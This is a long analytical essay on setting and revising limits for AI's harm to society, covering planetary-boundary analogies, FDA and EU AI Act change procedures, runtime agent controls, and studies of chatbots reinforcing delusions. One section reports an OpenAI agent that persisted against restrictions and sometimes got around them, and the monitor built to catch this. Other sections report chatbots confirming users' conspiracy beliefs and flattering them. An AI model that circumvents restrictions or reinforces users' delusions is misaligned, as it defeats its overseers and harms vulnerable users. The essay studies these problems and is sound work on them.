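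Resistance is a good reason to doubt that people's influence will decline smoothly, but it doesn't guarantee that they will keep it. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived and that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI. Workers have also relied on strikes, which lose much of their force if the employer can run the business without the strikers. Given these disagreements, 80,000 Hours seems right to say it is very uncertain about how likely gradual disempowerment is.

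### How scientists set a planetary boundary

Environmental science offers a model for limiting harm that builds up from many small contributions. In 2009, scientists led by Johan Rockström proposed planetary boundaries, which are limits to human pressure on nine natural systems and processes, such as the climate, fresh water and the ozone layer.

To set a boundary, the scientists first choose a control variable, a measurable quantity that tracks the pressure on the system. They then estimate the range in which serious or irreversible change might begin, which they call the zone of uncertainty. They put the boundary at the cautious end of that range.

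For climate change, one control variable is the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air. The 2015 version of the framework gives a zone of uncertainty from 350 to 450 parts per million and sets the boundary at the lower end, 350. The concentration was about 280 before industrialisation and is now above 420, so the world has crossed the boundary but is still below the top of the zone. Crossing the boundary means that the risk of serious change is rising, not that a disaster has already happened.

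The range comes from research, but placing the boundary at its cautious end is a judgement about how much risk to accept. Separating the two lets people dispute the judgement without disputing the measurements. The framework also lets scientists set a limit before they know exactly where the danger begins, and anyone setting a limit for AI and society faces the same uncertainty.

### Silicon Boundaries and the missing number

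The University of Oxford's Sustainable Finance Group and Theia Finance Labs are trying to build an equivalent for AI and related technologies, including social media and robotics. *Silicon Boundaries* (Thomä and Caldecott, 2026) launched the programme in March 2026. It defines a Silicon Boundary as a threshold beyond which a technology's contribution to social instability outweighs its benefits.

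Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *Silicon Boundaries*, the programme's overview, counts 45 boundaries in version 0.1 of the framework. The launch report says only "over thirty", although the items it lists add up to 45. They fall into nine categories:

- information integrity
- social cohesion
- political stability
- economic participation
- physical and mental health
- safety and security
- financial stability
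- rights and dignity
- environmental sustainability

Most of the items are names of harms, such as "algorithmic polarisation" or "erosion of community institutions". Loneliness, in the social cohesion category, illustrates how far the framework has been developed. Thomä and Caldecott explain why it matters by citing a 26% increase in the risk of death, which they compare to smoking 15 cigarettes a day. They suggest that screen time may cause loneliness by displacing time with other people, and ask at what point this displacement undermines social functioning. A diagram comparing the climate with society gives the climate boundary as 1.5°C of warming. For society, it lists screen time, the spread of digital services and computing power as possible measures, and gives the boundary as "???".

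| Part of the limit | Planetary boundary for climate change | Silicon Boundary for loneliness |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity to measure | Carbon dioxide in the air (one of two control variables) | Undecided; screen time is a candidate |
| Zone of uncertainty | 350 to 450 parts per million | None given |
| Boundary | 350 parts per million | "???" |

The mortality figure can't be used to set a boundary, because it compares lonely people with others and doesn't show how many people become lonely at a given level of use. Thomä and Caldecott also suggest that crossing a tipping point could affect health as much as turning most of the population into chain smokers. That would require technology to make most people lonely, and the report gives no evidence that this is likely.

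Thomä and Caldecott acknowledge that the numbers are missing. They describe the science as unsettled and leave definitions and thresholds to version 1. A company can't stay within a boundary that nobody has located, even though, as they rightly argue, the boundary can already exist. Version 0.1 is therefore better understood as a list of subjects to set limits on than as a set of limits.

Choosing a numerical limit for society will be harder than it was for the climate. Climate scientists can estimate the zone of uncertainty from physical models and records of past climates. There are no comparable records for chatbots, because no earlier society used them. Their effects are also hard to isolate by comparing countries that use them now, because those countries differ in wealth, politics and much else.

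Another difficulty is that the definition weighs harm against benefit. The planetary boundary for carbon dioxide stays at 350 parts per million however much people benefit from burning coal. Under the Silicon Boundaries definition, a technology could do more damage to public trust without crossing the boundary if it also made people richer. The Oxford group calls trust, working institutions and health preconditions for everything else, which makes them sound like what Bajcsy and Fisac call needs. But weighing harm against benefit treats them as values, which other gains can offset. Setting a minimum for each precondition would fit the group's reasoning better.

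### A boundary that moves

The Oxford group says its thresholds can change, because better regulation, training and institutions can help a society absorb more AI, while weaker safeguards can reduce how much it can absorb. The group contrasts this with the climate, where "the physics does not negotiate". Governments did negotiate the 1.5°C target in Paris in 2015, so the contrast is less sharp than it sounds, but a society can still change its tolerance for AI much more easily than it can change how much warming an ice sheet can withstand.

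A safe limit on AI use can rise over time, but use must always stay below it. Similarly, engineers can raise a bridge's maximum weight for lorries if they strengthen the bridge before the heavier lorries cross. Suppose a society can absorb 100 units of AI use. It currently uses 90, and use is growing by 20 a year. The government expects new training and regulation to raise the limit to 125 over the same year, so it allows use to grow to 110. If the measures raise the limit to only 105, use will exceed it.

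In that example, the government acted on a forecast. To apply a limit, it would hold use at 100 until somebody had measured an increase in what society could absorb. The same boundary can serve as a forecast or a limit, depending on whether permission to expand comes before or after the evidence of adaptation. Thomä and Caldecott say that society can avoid crossing the boundaries if it constrains computing or if technology moves the boundaries outward, the same two options Aubin described for a system at the edge of its permitted region. They don't say whether permission should wait for the evidence.

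The use of AI might also push the boundary inward. One of Thomä and Caldecott's open questions is whether these technologies could erode the conditions needed to deploy them safely. Suppose the boundary falls by 10 in every year that begins with use above 80, and the government can cut use by at most 5 a year. A society starts with use at 95 and the boundary at 100. After one year of the fastest possible cuts, both are 90. After two years, use is 85 and the boundary is 80. The society started within its boundary but outside the safe set, like the car that is too close to the traffic jam to stop.

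If this kind of erosion is real, a regulator would have to track how fast the boundary is moving as well as where it is, as with a user's growing reliance. Nobody has yet measured the boundary's speed or its position.

### Who could enforce it

Crossing a planetary boundary brings no automatic penalty either. Thomä and Caldecott's report shows that the world had crossed seven of the nine by 2025. The boundary for ozone depletion is one of the two not crossed, largely because governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Governments could identify these chemicals, and relatively few companies made them.

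Harm to society from AI is much harder to trace. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a risk with many agents and no single defining event. It concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen downstream, by managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met.

Blame is a poor basis for enforcement. For example, suppose a newspaper can survive losing 40% of its readers, and three chatbots each take 25%. No chatbot takes enough readers to close the newspaper alone. Each company could also truthfully say that the newspaper would have closed without its chatbot, because the other two would still have taken 50%.

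Climate policy can avoid this problem because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it, so governments can add up emissions and share out a budget. Thomä and Caldecott reproduce one such budget for staying within 2°C of warming. It allowed 886 billion tonnes between 2000 and 2050, of which 565 billion were left by 2011. An hour of computing, by contrast, might help a doctor read a scan or keep a lonely teenager talking to a chatbot until 3 a.m. Thomä and Caldecott accept that the effects depend on how people use the technology, and suggest that limiting personal use might make sense while use in healthcare grows. A cap on total computing would be relatively easy to check, but it would restrict healthcare as well as personal use.

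The programme currently assesses whether, and how, a company increases or decreases the safe operating space. An investor could use the results to choose between two companies, but a regulator couldn't add up a thousand results of "slightly decreases" and compare the total with a boundary.

Rules for a whole class of systems look more practical because they don't require proving which deployment caused the harm. 80,000 Hours reports that Kulveit's group suggests progressive taxes on AI revenue and mandatory human oversight. In the newspaper case, a government could charge every chatbot company that answers questions about local news and spend the money on local reporting. It would need evidence that chatbots as a group were taking readers away, which is far easier to get than proof against one company.

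Kasirzadeh proposes monitoring by a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators track risks to the whole banking system. This suits the problem better than a single AI regulator, since a labour ministry already collects employment figures and a health ministry already studies loneliness. But financial regulators can also order banks to act. A network that only shared data could report that society had crossed a boundary but not act on it. Somebody in each country would therefore need the authority to tighten the rules when the figures got worse.

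That authority would face organised opposition. Jedlička expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to join the owners of AI in a powerful bloc that defends its expansion. That bloc is likely to grow as a society relies more on these systems, so a government that waits for clear proof of harm may find the limit much harder to impose.

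## Limits revised while the system runs

Anyone who sets a limit before release can use only what they know at the time. If the system and its users keep changing, the limit may become too loose, too strict, or irrelevant to the harm it was meant to prevent. Some regulators and engineers therefore put more effort into the procedure for changing a limit, which sets out who may change it, on what evidence, and in which direction. Medical regulators already have such a procedure in law.

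### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

In the United States, a company generally needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. This rule is reasonable for a hip implant but awkward for software that its maker wants to retrain every few months. In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The company can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

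The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan describe each change the company intends to make and how the company will develop and test it, including the score the new version has to reach. The plan should also assess the benefits and risks of the changes. It can cover software that updates itself automatically, which the FDA calls "continuous learning", as well as updates that people carry out.

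The current version of the guidance dates from 18 August 2025, according to National Law Review. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) calls for the same three components.

Baumhardt (2025) notes in *Small Change* that the FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific modifications in these plans, so a promise to improve the model as new data arrive would be too vague. The guidance isn't binding, but by law a device generally counts as "adulterated and misbranded" if the company departs from its plan, and the FDA can respond with measures such as seizure or an injunction.

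### An update to heart-scan software

Caption Health's AutoEF software uses ultrasound images to estimate the ejection fraction, the share of blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat. The company built the algorithm with deep learning and locked it before validating it. FDA documents describe a later version that adds a change control plan to the device already on the market.

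Suppose, as an invented example, that the plan lets the company retrain AutoEF on scans from more hospitals as long as its average error stays at or below 6 percentage points. The company first checks that the plan covers the change. It then retrains the algorithm and tests it on scans that weren't used for training, generally from other hospitals. If the average error is 5.5 points, the company records the result, updates the labelling so that doctors know what has changed, and releases the new version without needing another FDA review.

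If the average error is 6.4 points, the company can't release the update under the plan. The company is free to make changes that stay within the error limit, but raising the limit to 6.5 would change the plan, and the FDA would have to authorise the new plan first.

FDA made the same distinction when it cleared Cardiac Guidance, another Caption Health product. Changes consistent with the plan need no new notification, but a major change in the device's intended use requires one. The agency has since created a regulatory category for software of this general kind. FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging Software* puts that category in class II, the middle of three risk classes, with special controls.

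Many companies get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change control plan, FDA also requires the company to compare its new device with the version FDA reviewed, as it was before any changes under the plan. Otherwise each company could compare its device with the latest update of another company's, and the standard could slip a little each time.

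However, change control plans only cover changes to the device. A doctor who used to check AutoEF's estimate by hand may stop doing so after a year of good results. The plan wouldn't require a new test, because the conditions of use would have changed but the software wouldn't have. The approach also relies on a measurable standard of success. Specialists can measure an ejection fraction and compare it with the software's estimate, but a company would find it much harder to set a pass mark for a chatbot's advice about a marriage.

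### Learning systems in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 takes a similar approach to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Before putting such a system on the market, the provider has to complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43, a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

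Article 43 makes an exception like the FDA's for systems that keep learning after release. Changes to the system and its performance don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation.

Article 15 requires providers to develop learning systems in a way that eliminates or reduces, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Providers must also take suitable measures against any such feedback loops. For example, if a hiring tool rejects most applicants from one college and its developer retrains it on the performance of the people hired, the new data will contain very little evidence that the tool was wrong about that college.

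This provision covers influence that returns to the system as data. It doesn't clearly cover a recruiter who stops forming an independent opinion of applicants, unless the recruiter's decisions are also used as inputs. Article 14 partly fills this gap by requiring providers to design systems so that the people overseeing a system can remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, but it doesn't require anyone to measure that awareness or keep it within a set range.

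The EU's procedure also involves less outside review. The FDA has to authorise a change control plan, but for most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including hiring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. A company could therefore write a broad list of future changes and approve it itself, although the authorities could challenge this later.

None of these duties applies yet. An amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even then, an ordinary chatbot won't count as high-risk just because many people depend on it.

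### Keeping a safety case current

A change control plan works when a company can list its changes beforehand. Many AI developers can't, but they can instead keep checking whether their reasons for believing the system is safe are still valid. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power write these reasons down in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use.

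*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. It applies this method to a government system that helps evaluate companies' bids for public contracts. In a simplified version with invented details, the claim might be that the system is no more likely than human assessors to favour a poor bid. The evidence is a test on 200 past bids. The argument is that future bids will resemble those 200 and that officials will read each bid before they accept the system's ranking.

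Several events would void this safety case. The company that supplies the underlying language model might update it, and the test results would then describe a system that the government no longer uses. Lee and colleagues point out that such updates can happen without notice and outside the system owner's control. Bidders might learn to write in a style that gets better results from the model, so that new tenders no longer resembled the old ones. Or the officials might stop reading the bids. In each case the claim might still be true, but the government would no longer have good reason to believe it.

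In traditional engineering, the safety argument for a system usually changes little between the time the system passes its checks and the next design change or certification. Lee and colleagues want developers to update the argument continually with results from tests and from monitoring in use, and to link its claims to live measurements. For the tender system, the government could record how long officials spend on each bid. If the typical time fell from 40 minutes to 5, somebody would have to re-examine the part of the argument that assumes careful reading.

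Lee and colleagues also envisage developers building the safety case, a government body or accredited third party checking it, and a registry keeping each approved version so that auditors could trace what had changed. The registry matters because the easiest way to keep a safety case current is to weaken its claims until they match the evidence.

Comparisons with a baseline are especially easy to weaken in this way. AI systems often have no agreed right answer to test against, so developers may instead argue that a new version is no worse than what came before. Suppose a company accepts any update that is at most 1% less accurate than the previous version. After ten updates, accuracy could have fallen by almost 10%, although every update passed. Comparing each version with the original would expose the decline, so the FDA's rule about the reviewed version of a device is a good one to copy.

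### Automation that may tighten a limit but never loosen it

People may not be able to review a safety case quickly enough for an AI agent that takes hundreds of actions an hour. In *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, Marín and Chaudhary (2026) propose software that adjusts an agent's limits while the agent works. Their Agent Viability Framework, which builds on viability theory, addresses agents that stay within their permissions but become unsafe as their behaviour drifts.

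The basic rule compares *S*, the observed evidence that an agent is acting normally, with an estimate of the risk that isn't visible in any single action. The software allows an action only if

$$S(x) \ge U(x) + SB(x) + RG(x) + \varepsilon$$

Here *U* measures how far the agent's recent behaviour has moved from its usual pattern. *SB* measures whether the controlling software treats some groups differently, for instance by blocking actions that concern them more often. *RG* covers sequences of actions that are harmful only in combination, and ε is a safety margin. In one of Marín and Chaudhary's examples, a bank requires a second approval for transfers of $5,000 or more, and an attacker makes five transfers of $4,800 to the same account. Each transfer is allowed, but together they move $24,000 without a second approval.

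Two of the framework's three requirements are monitoring and anticipation. Monitoring means keeping a record across many actions, because the software can't detect drift from a single action. Anticipation means estimating when the agent will cross a limit and acting beforehand. To make this estimate, the software combines its measurements into a viability index between −1 and 1, fits a straight line to the last 50 values, and calculates the time until the index reaches zero. Even an index that looks healthy, such as 0.6, will reach zero in about 35 seconds if it is falling by 0.017 a second.

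The last requirement, monotonic restriction, is that an automatic intervention can only make the limits stricter. If the agent is at the edge of its permitted region and no stricter setting is available, the software stops the agent and hands control to a person. Marín and Chaudhary's main reason is security. If software could relax a limit after a run of apparent false alarms, an attacker might be able to produce false alarms until it did. They also argue that mistakes caused by strict limits are easier to undo than mistakes caused by loose ones, since a person can review and reverse a wrongly blocked payment but may be unable to recover money that has gone to a thief.

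Anticipation works less well when only one kind of risk is growing. Marín and Chaudhary work through an example in which an agent screens 500 loan applications, and the controlling software blocks a steadily growing share of those from a minority group, while the share for everyone else stays the same. The permitted gap between the two shares is 25 percentage points. After 300 applications, the index is still 0.76, because it is a weighted average and the other measurements are fine. The straight-line forecast puts trouble at about application 1,519, but the gap passes 25 points at about application 481.

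In the example, a separate target for the gap triggers tighter limits at application 300, so the software acts in time. Marín and Chaudhary call the index's estimate conservative, but an estimate that puts the danger too late is less safe than one that puts it too early. They suggest predicting each measurement separately, which seems a clear improvement.

### Tightening has to outpace drift

Stricter limits only help if they take effect faster than the risk grows. Marín and Chaudhary express this as a condition:

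$$\nu_{\max} \ge C \cdot \beta_{\max}$$

Here β is the fastest rate of drift, ν is the fastest rate at which the software can tighten the limits, and *C* depends on the safety margins and on how strongly the agent's behaviour responds to tightening. Suppose *C* is 1 and the agent is 10 points from its limit:

- If drift adds 3 points of risk a day and tightening can remove 4, the agent stays within its limit.
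- If drift adds 6 points a day and tightening can remove 4, the agent reaches its limit after 5 days.

The user whose reliance grew by 0.10 a week had the same problem, because the chatbot could not slow that growth quickly enough. If drift never stops, even an operator that keeps pace for a while could eventually be unable to tighten the software's settings any further, because each setting has a strictest permitted value.

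Marín and Chaudhary assume that the condition holds and leave checking it on real agents to later work. They prove the weaker claim that the agent either stays within its limits or has been stopped, which follows almost immediately because stopping is always an option. Their paper reports no quantitative evaluation, so it gives no detection or false alarm rates and no comparison with simpler methods. The bank and loan examples are calculations from assumed numbers.

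Stopping is also a better fallback for some systems than for others. A bank can hold a transfer until morning with little harm. But the earlier driving tests showed that halting does not help a car that is about to hit something, and a companion chatbot that suddenly stopped replying might distress a user who had come to depend on it.

Marín and Chaudhary allow two exceptions to the ban on loosening. When a limit has become too tight, a person can relax it, or a slower learning component can choose a different threshold based on accumulated results. That component receives a penalty of 2 for blocking a harmless action and 1 for missing a harmful one. Over time, these penalties could favour looser thresholds, which conflicts with Marín and Chaudhary's preference for overestimating risk. An operator adopting the framework would do well to swap the two penalties or require a person to approve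 every loosening.

### OpenAI's pause of a long-running agent

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes revising the safeguards for a real agent in this way, although people made the decisions. The agent was a model designed to work alone for very long periods, and OpenAI had given some of its staff monitored access to it. Earlier models tended to give up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it. OpenAI's existing tests had not captured this behaviour.

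OpenAI paused access and used the incidents to write new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, since forgetting them had contributed to the problem. The main new safeguard was a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions instead of each action separately. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if it was a false alarm.

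OpenAI then recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited internal access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

This is the best evidence in favour of revising limits during operation, because OpenAI learned about the failures only by using the model. The model would have kept passing a fixed set of tests. However, the evidence comes from OpenAI's own account, which gives no detection or false-alarm rates. The model also may not have attempted the same actions in the recreated situations, so the comparison between the old and new safeguards is approximate.

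Letting users dismiss alerts creates another loop between the system and its users. Someone who has dismissed twenty false alarms in a row will probably read the twenty-first alert less carefully. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of the safeguards cautious and has since adjusted them to interrupt people less often. It says this did not weaken them. Fewer interruptions may well make users more attentive to the ones that remain. Outsiders can't tell from OpenAI's account whether the safeguards now interrupt people too often or too rarely.

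### Who may loosen a limit

The main objection to revisable limits is that companies will revise them in their own favour. A strict limit costs a company money every day, while the harm it prevents may be uncertain, far off, or borne by someone else. Each review gives the company a chance to relax the limit a little, and it can usually find a plausible reason for doing so.

Anthropic's pause commitment is the clearest example. In 2023, the company promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. It removed that promise in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026 (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026; Transformer, *The end of voluntary pauses*, 2026). Under version 3.0, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.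 The policy now relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

A serious argument for the change is that if one developer stops and its rivals don't, the most powerful models may come from less careful companies, and the pause may not make anybody safer. But Anthropic's rivals were already racing it in 2023, and a pause was always going to be expensive. The promise was useful only if Anthropic kept it when competition made that expensive. OpenAI's clause on marginal risk has the same weakness.

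Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment is evidence against limits that a company can revise alone, and also against relying on fixed limits. The commitment was supposed to be firm, but Anthropic removed it by publishing a new version of its own policy. Declaring a limit permanent does little to protect it if the company that benefits from loosening it can also rewrite it. This is only one case, and nobody outside Anthropic can say how much of the decision was due to commercial pressure and how much to a sincere belief that a pause by Anthropic alone would achieve nothing.

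Banning all loosening would create a different problem. Suppose an assistant can spend $100 without asking its user, and its software cuts that amount by 2% after each false alarm. With one false alarm a week, the limit falls to about $35 within a year, although nothing has gone wrong. The user may get so tired of approving small purchases that they turn the safeguard off, a much larger loosening than anyone would have approved on purpose.

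A better rule would let software or staff tighten a limit immediately, on weak evidence, because a mistake would usually be easy to undo. Loosening the limit would require stronger evidence and the agreement of somebody who doesn't profit from the result. The FDA's procedure already treats loosening this way. Caption Health can retrain AutoEF as often as its plan allows, but only the FDA can authorise a larger permitted error.

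Outside approval is slow, so a regulator couldn't review every checkpoint when Cursor releases a new one every few hours. It could instead approve the range within which Cursor's automatic updates must stay, along with the tests that enforce it, and then review only requests to widen the range. For most chatbots, no regulator currently has that role. The company that wants a looser limit usually also decides whether the evidence supports it.

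## Does harm depend on capability or on how the interaction develops?

Suppose someone talks to a chatbot every night for three months and ends up convinced that the neighbours are spying on them. The cause may be the chatbot's capability, if it is a new model that argues better than its predecessor. It may be the length or intensity of the interaction, if months of warm agreement had an effect that a single night would not have had. Or the person may have been vulnerable, perhaps already becoming ill, and would have reached the same belief without a chatbot.

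Each explanation calls for a different limit. If more capable models do more damage, a capability threshold makes sense. If harm builds up over many replies, a limit on how the interaction develops would work better. If only a few people are harmed, a company could concentrate on protecting them. All three explanations may be partly true, so a study can separate their effects only if it changes one factor and keeps the others the same.

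A model's warmth or agreeableness is part of the interaction's intensity, not the model's capability. A company can make a model more flattering with a few lines of instructions, without changing its abilities.

### Distorted beliefs in 1.5 million Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic when they wrote the paper. The study looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's moral judgements, or take over decisions that depend on the user's values. For example, a user hands over such a decision by asking Claude to write a break-up message and sending it unchanged.

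A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe". It found severe potential for reality distortion in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude told users that technical glitches and social media posts were proof of a conspiracy against them. In 0.048% of conversations, there were signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief. The model also checked for these signs in conversations with only moderate potential, so the 0.048% is not a subset of the 0.076%.

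At 100 million conversations a day, these rates would mean about 76,000 conversations with severe potential for distortion and 48,000 with signs of actual distortion. The second figure is probably too low, since people who later regret a belief seldom return to the same conversation to say so. The ratings are also rough. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, and a "moderate" conversation rated "severe" would still count as a match.

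The risk varied greatly by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems, compared with under 1% of those about software. Differences in capability can't explain much of this gap, because about 60% of all the conversations used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The gap also doesn't show that long conversations are dangerous, because a request to fix code rarely gives a chatbot the chance to judge someone's relationship.

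The course of the conversation mattered more for some problems than for others. Distorted beliefs usually escalated as users asked for confirmation, got it, and built on it. Requests for moral verdicts and ready-made decisions mostly stayed steady. A safeguard designed to detect escalation would therefore work better for a growing conspiracy theory than for repeated requests to write texts to an ex-partner. Sharma and colleagues studied each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow anyone from one week to the next.

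Some evidence also supports the vulnerability explanation. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. The more vulnerable the user seemed, the more often the conversation had the potential to disempower them and showed signs of having done so. However, the same model rated both vulnerability and disempowerment from the same transcript, so a distressing conversation could have raised both ratings.

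### A rise with too many possible causes

Claude's ordinary conversations are kept only for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June.

The rise continued over several months instead of coming in one jump, which makes it less likely that more capable models were to blame, although Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 around that time. People also discussed risky topics more often, but the rates also rose within those topics. Signs of vulnerability became more common, perhaps because people had grown more comfortable confiding in Claude.

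The rise could also come from a change in which conversations users rate. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations, of which 500 are complaints about simple mistakes and 20, or 2%, are disempowering. If a better model halves the complaints, the disempowering share rises to 20 out of 750, or 2.7%, even though no more people are being disempowered. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any single cause, which seems right because the models, the users and their reasons for rating conversations may all have changed in the same year.

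Users gave the flagged conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, even when they had adopted a distorted belief, presumably because they didn't know it was distorted. But approval was well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that conflicted with their values, and many said they regretted it.

Anthropic doesn't train directly on user approval alone, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores replies during training for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Claude wrote 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the highest-scoring replies didn't change the share of disempowering ones much. The preference model therefore didn't favor such replies the way users seem to, but it offered little protection against them.

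### Four paths of influence

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) studied how false beliefs grow, using 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people. Many of the logs came from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. A language model labelled 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion.

Mehta and colleagues then estimated how much each delusional message raised the odds of another. They assumed that a message has an immediate strength β, which fades at a rate λ with each later turn of the speaker it influences:

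$$\text{influence after } k \text{ turns} = \beta e^{-\lambda k}, \qquad \text{half-life} = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda}$$

Strength is on a logarithmic scale, so adding 1 multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 2.7. The last column below gives the average influence at any moment, accounting for how the effects of earlier messages build up and fade.

| Path of influence | Immediate strength | Half-life in turns | Average influence |
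|---|---|---|---|
| Person on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on person | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Person on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

People had a strong but brief effect on chatbots. Three turns after a delusional message, a person's influence on the chatbot had fallen from 5.68 to about 0.06, while the chatbot's influence on the person had fallen only from 1.25 to about 0.1.

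The largest average influence was the chatbot's effect on itself. A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, including any delusion it has already endorsed. If the chatbot endorsed a delusion in every message, the effects on its own later messages would build up to about 4.2 times the effect of a single message. A person's effects on the chatbot fade quickly, so they would build up to only 1.3 times.

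This is good evidence that the path of a conversation matters. It also makes capability and path harder to separate, because researchers are working to make language models more self-consistent. Consistency is useful in a long project but harmful once the model has told someone they are a prophet. Mehta and colleagues recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover after endorsing a delusion, as well as whether it avoids endorsing one.

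The statistical model fitted the messages much worse when it left out the chatbot's influence on the person. This shows that a chatbot's messages help to predict the person's later ones, but not that they cause them. A week of bad sleep, for example, could affect both the person's messages and the chatbot's replies. The labels were also imperfect, since most human raters disagreed with the label for about a third of the users' messages labelled as delusional.

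The sample leaves the other two explanations open. All 19 people sent in their logs for a study of chatbot harms, so there was no comparison group of similar people who stayed well. Ten of them mostly used GPT‑4o, one used GPT‑5, and the model was unknown for the other eight, which is too little data to compare weaker and stronger models.

### Two copies of a small model

Making people delusional on purpose would be unethical, so Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) simulated the users in *Technological folie à deux*. (The title refers to a psychiatric condition in which two people share and reinforce one delusion.) One copy of GPT‑4o-mini played a user with a set level of paranoia, who worried that colleagues had left them out of a lunch. Another played a chatbot with one of six conversational styles, from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Each of the 300 conversations lasted ten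 turns, and a third copy rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10.

Paranoia spread in both directions. A one-point rise in the user's paranoia was associated with a 0.45-point rise in the chatbot's next message, and a one-point rise in the chatbot's with a 0.37-point rise in the user's. Because the "user" was a language model, the simulation is better evidence of GPT‑4o-mini's tendency to adapt to paranoid messages than of how people form beliefs. It does show that a small model can produce this feedback loop in ten turns.

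Real people are also influenced by much simpler systems. Dohnány and colleagues cite experiments by Glickman and Sharot (2025) as evidence that biased AI systems can shift human judgements. Those systems weren't chatbots, so people can pick up bias even from a system that can't hold a conversation. The experiments tested perceptual, emotional and social judgements, which are very different from delusions.

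### Heavy use in a four-week trial

A randomised trial can rule out many of these alternative causes. For the MIT and OpenAI study *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. Everyone used GPT‑4o.

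People who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end, socialised less with other people, and were more emotionally dependent on it. This is weaker support for time limits than it looks, because Fang and colleagues did not randomly assign how long people used it. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged nearly 28. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result.

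*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) lists two preregistered research questions, one about voice and one about conversation topic, and the results for both were mixed. For the same amount of use, people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, but this advantage shrank with heavy use. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than conversations on freely chosen topics, but less dependent.

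Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but every group used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could have caused the fall. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), some participants spent at least ten minutes a day with a companion chatbot for three weeks while a control group played word games. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships. The chatbot users reported a stronger desire to connect with other people after one week and after two, the opposite of what one would expect if the chatbot were replacing their friends.

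### Changing only the chatbot's manner

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. People in the chatbot groups discussed personal problems with their chatbot every other day. The chatbots had the same instructions on tone and format, and differed only in how they responded to the user's views.

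People who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral one. They were also almost as inclined to seek advice from the chatbot as from friends and family. The difference in satisfaction is small, and Ibrahim and colleagues registered this measure as exploratory, so another team should repeat the test before anyone bases a limit on it.

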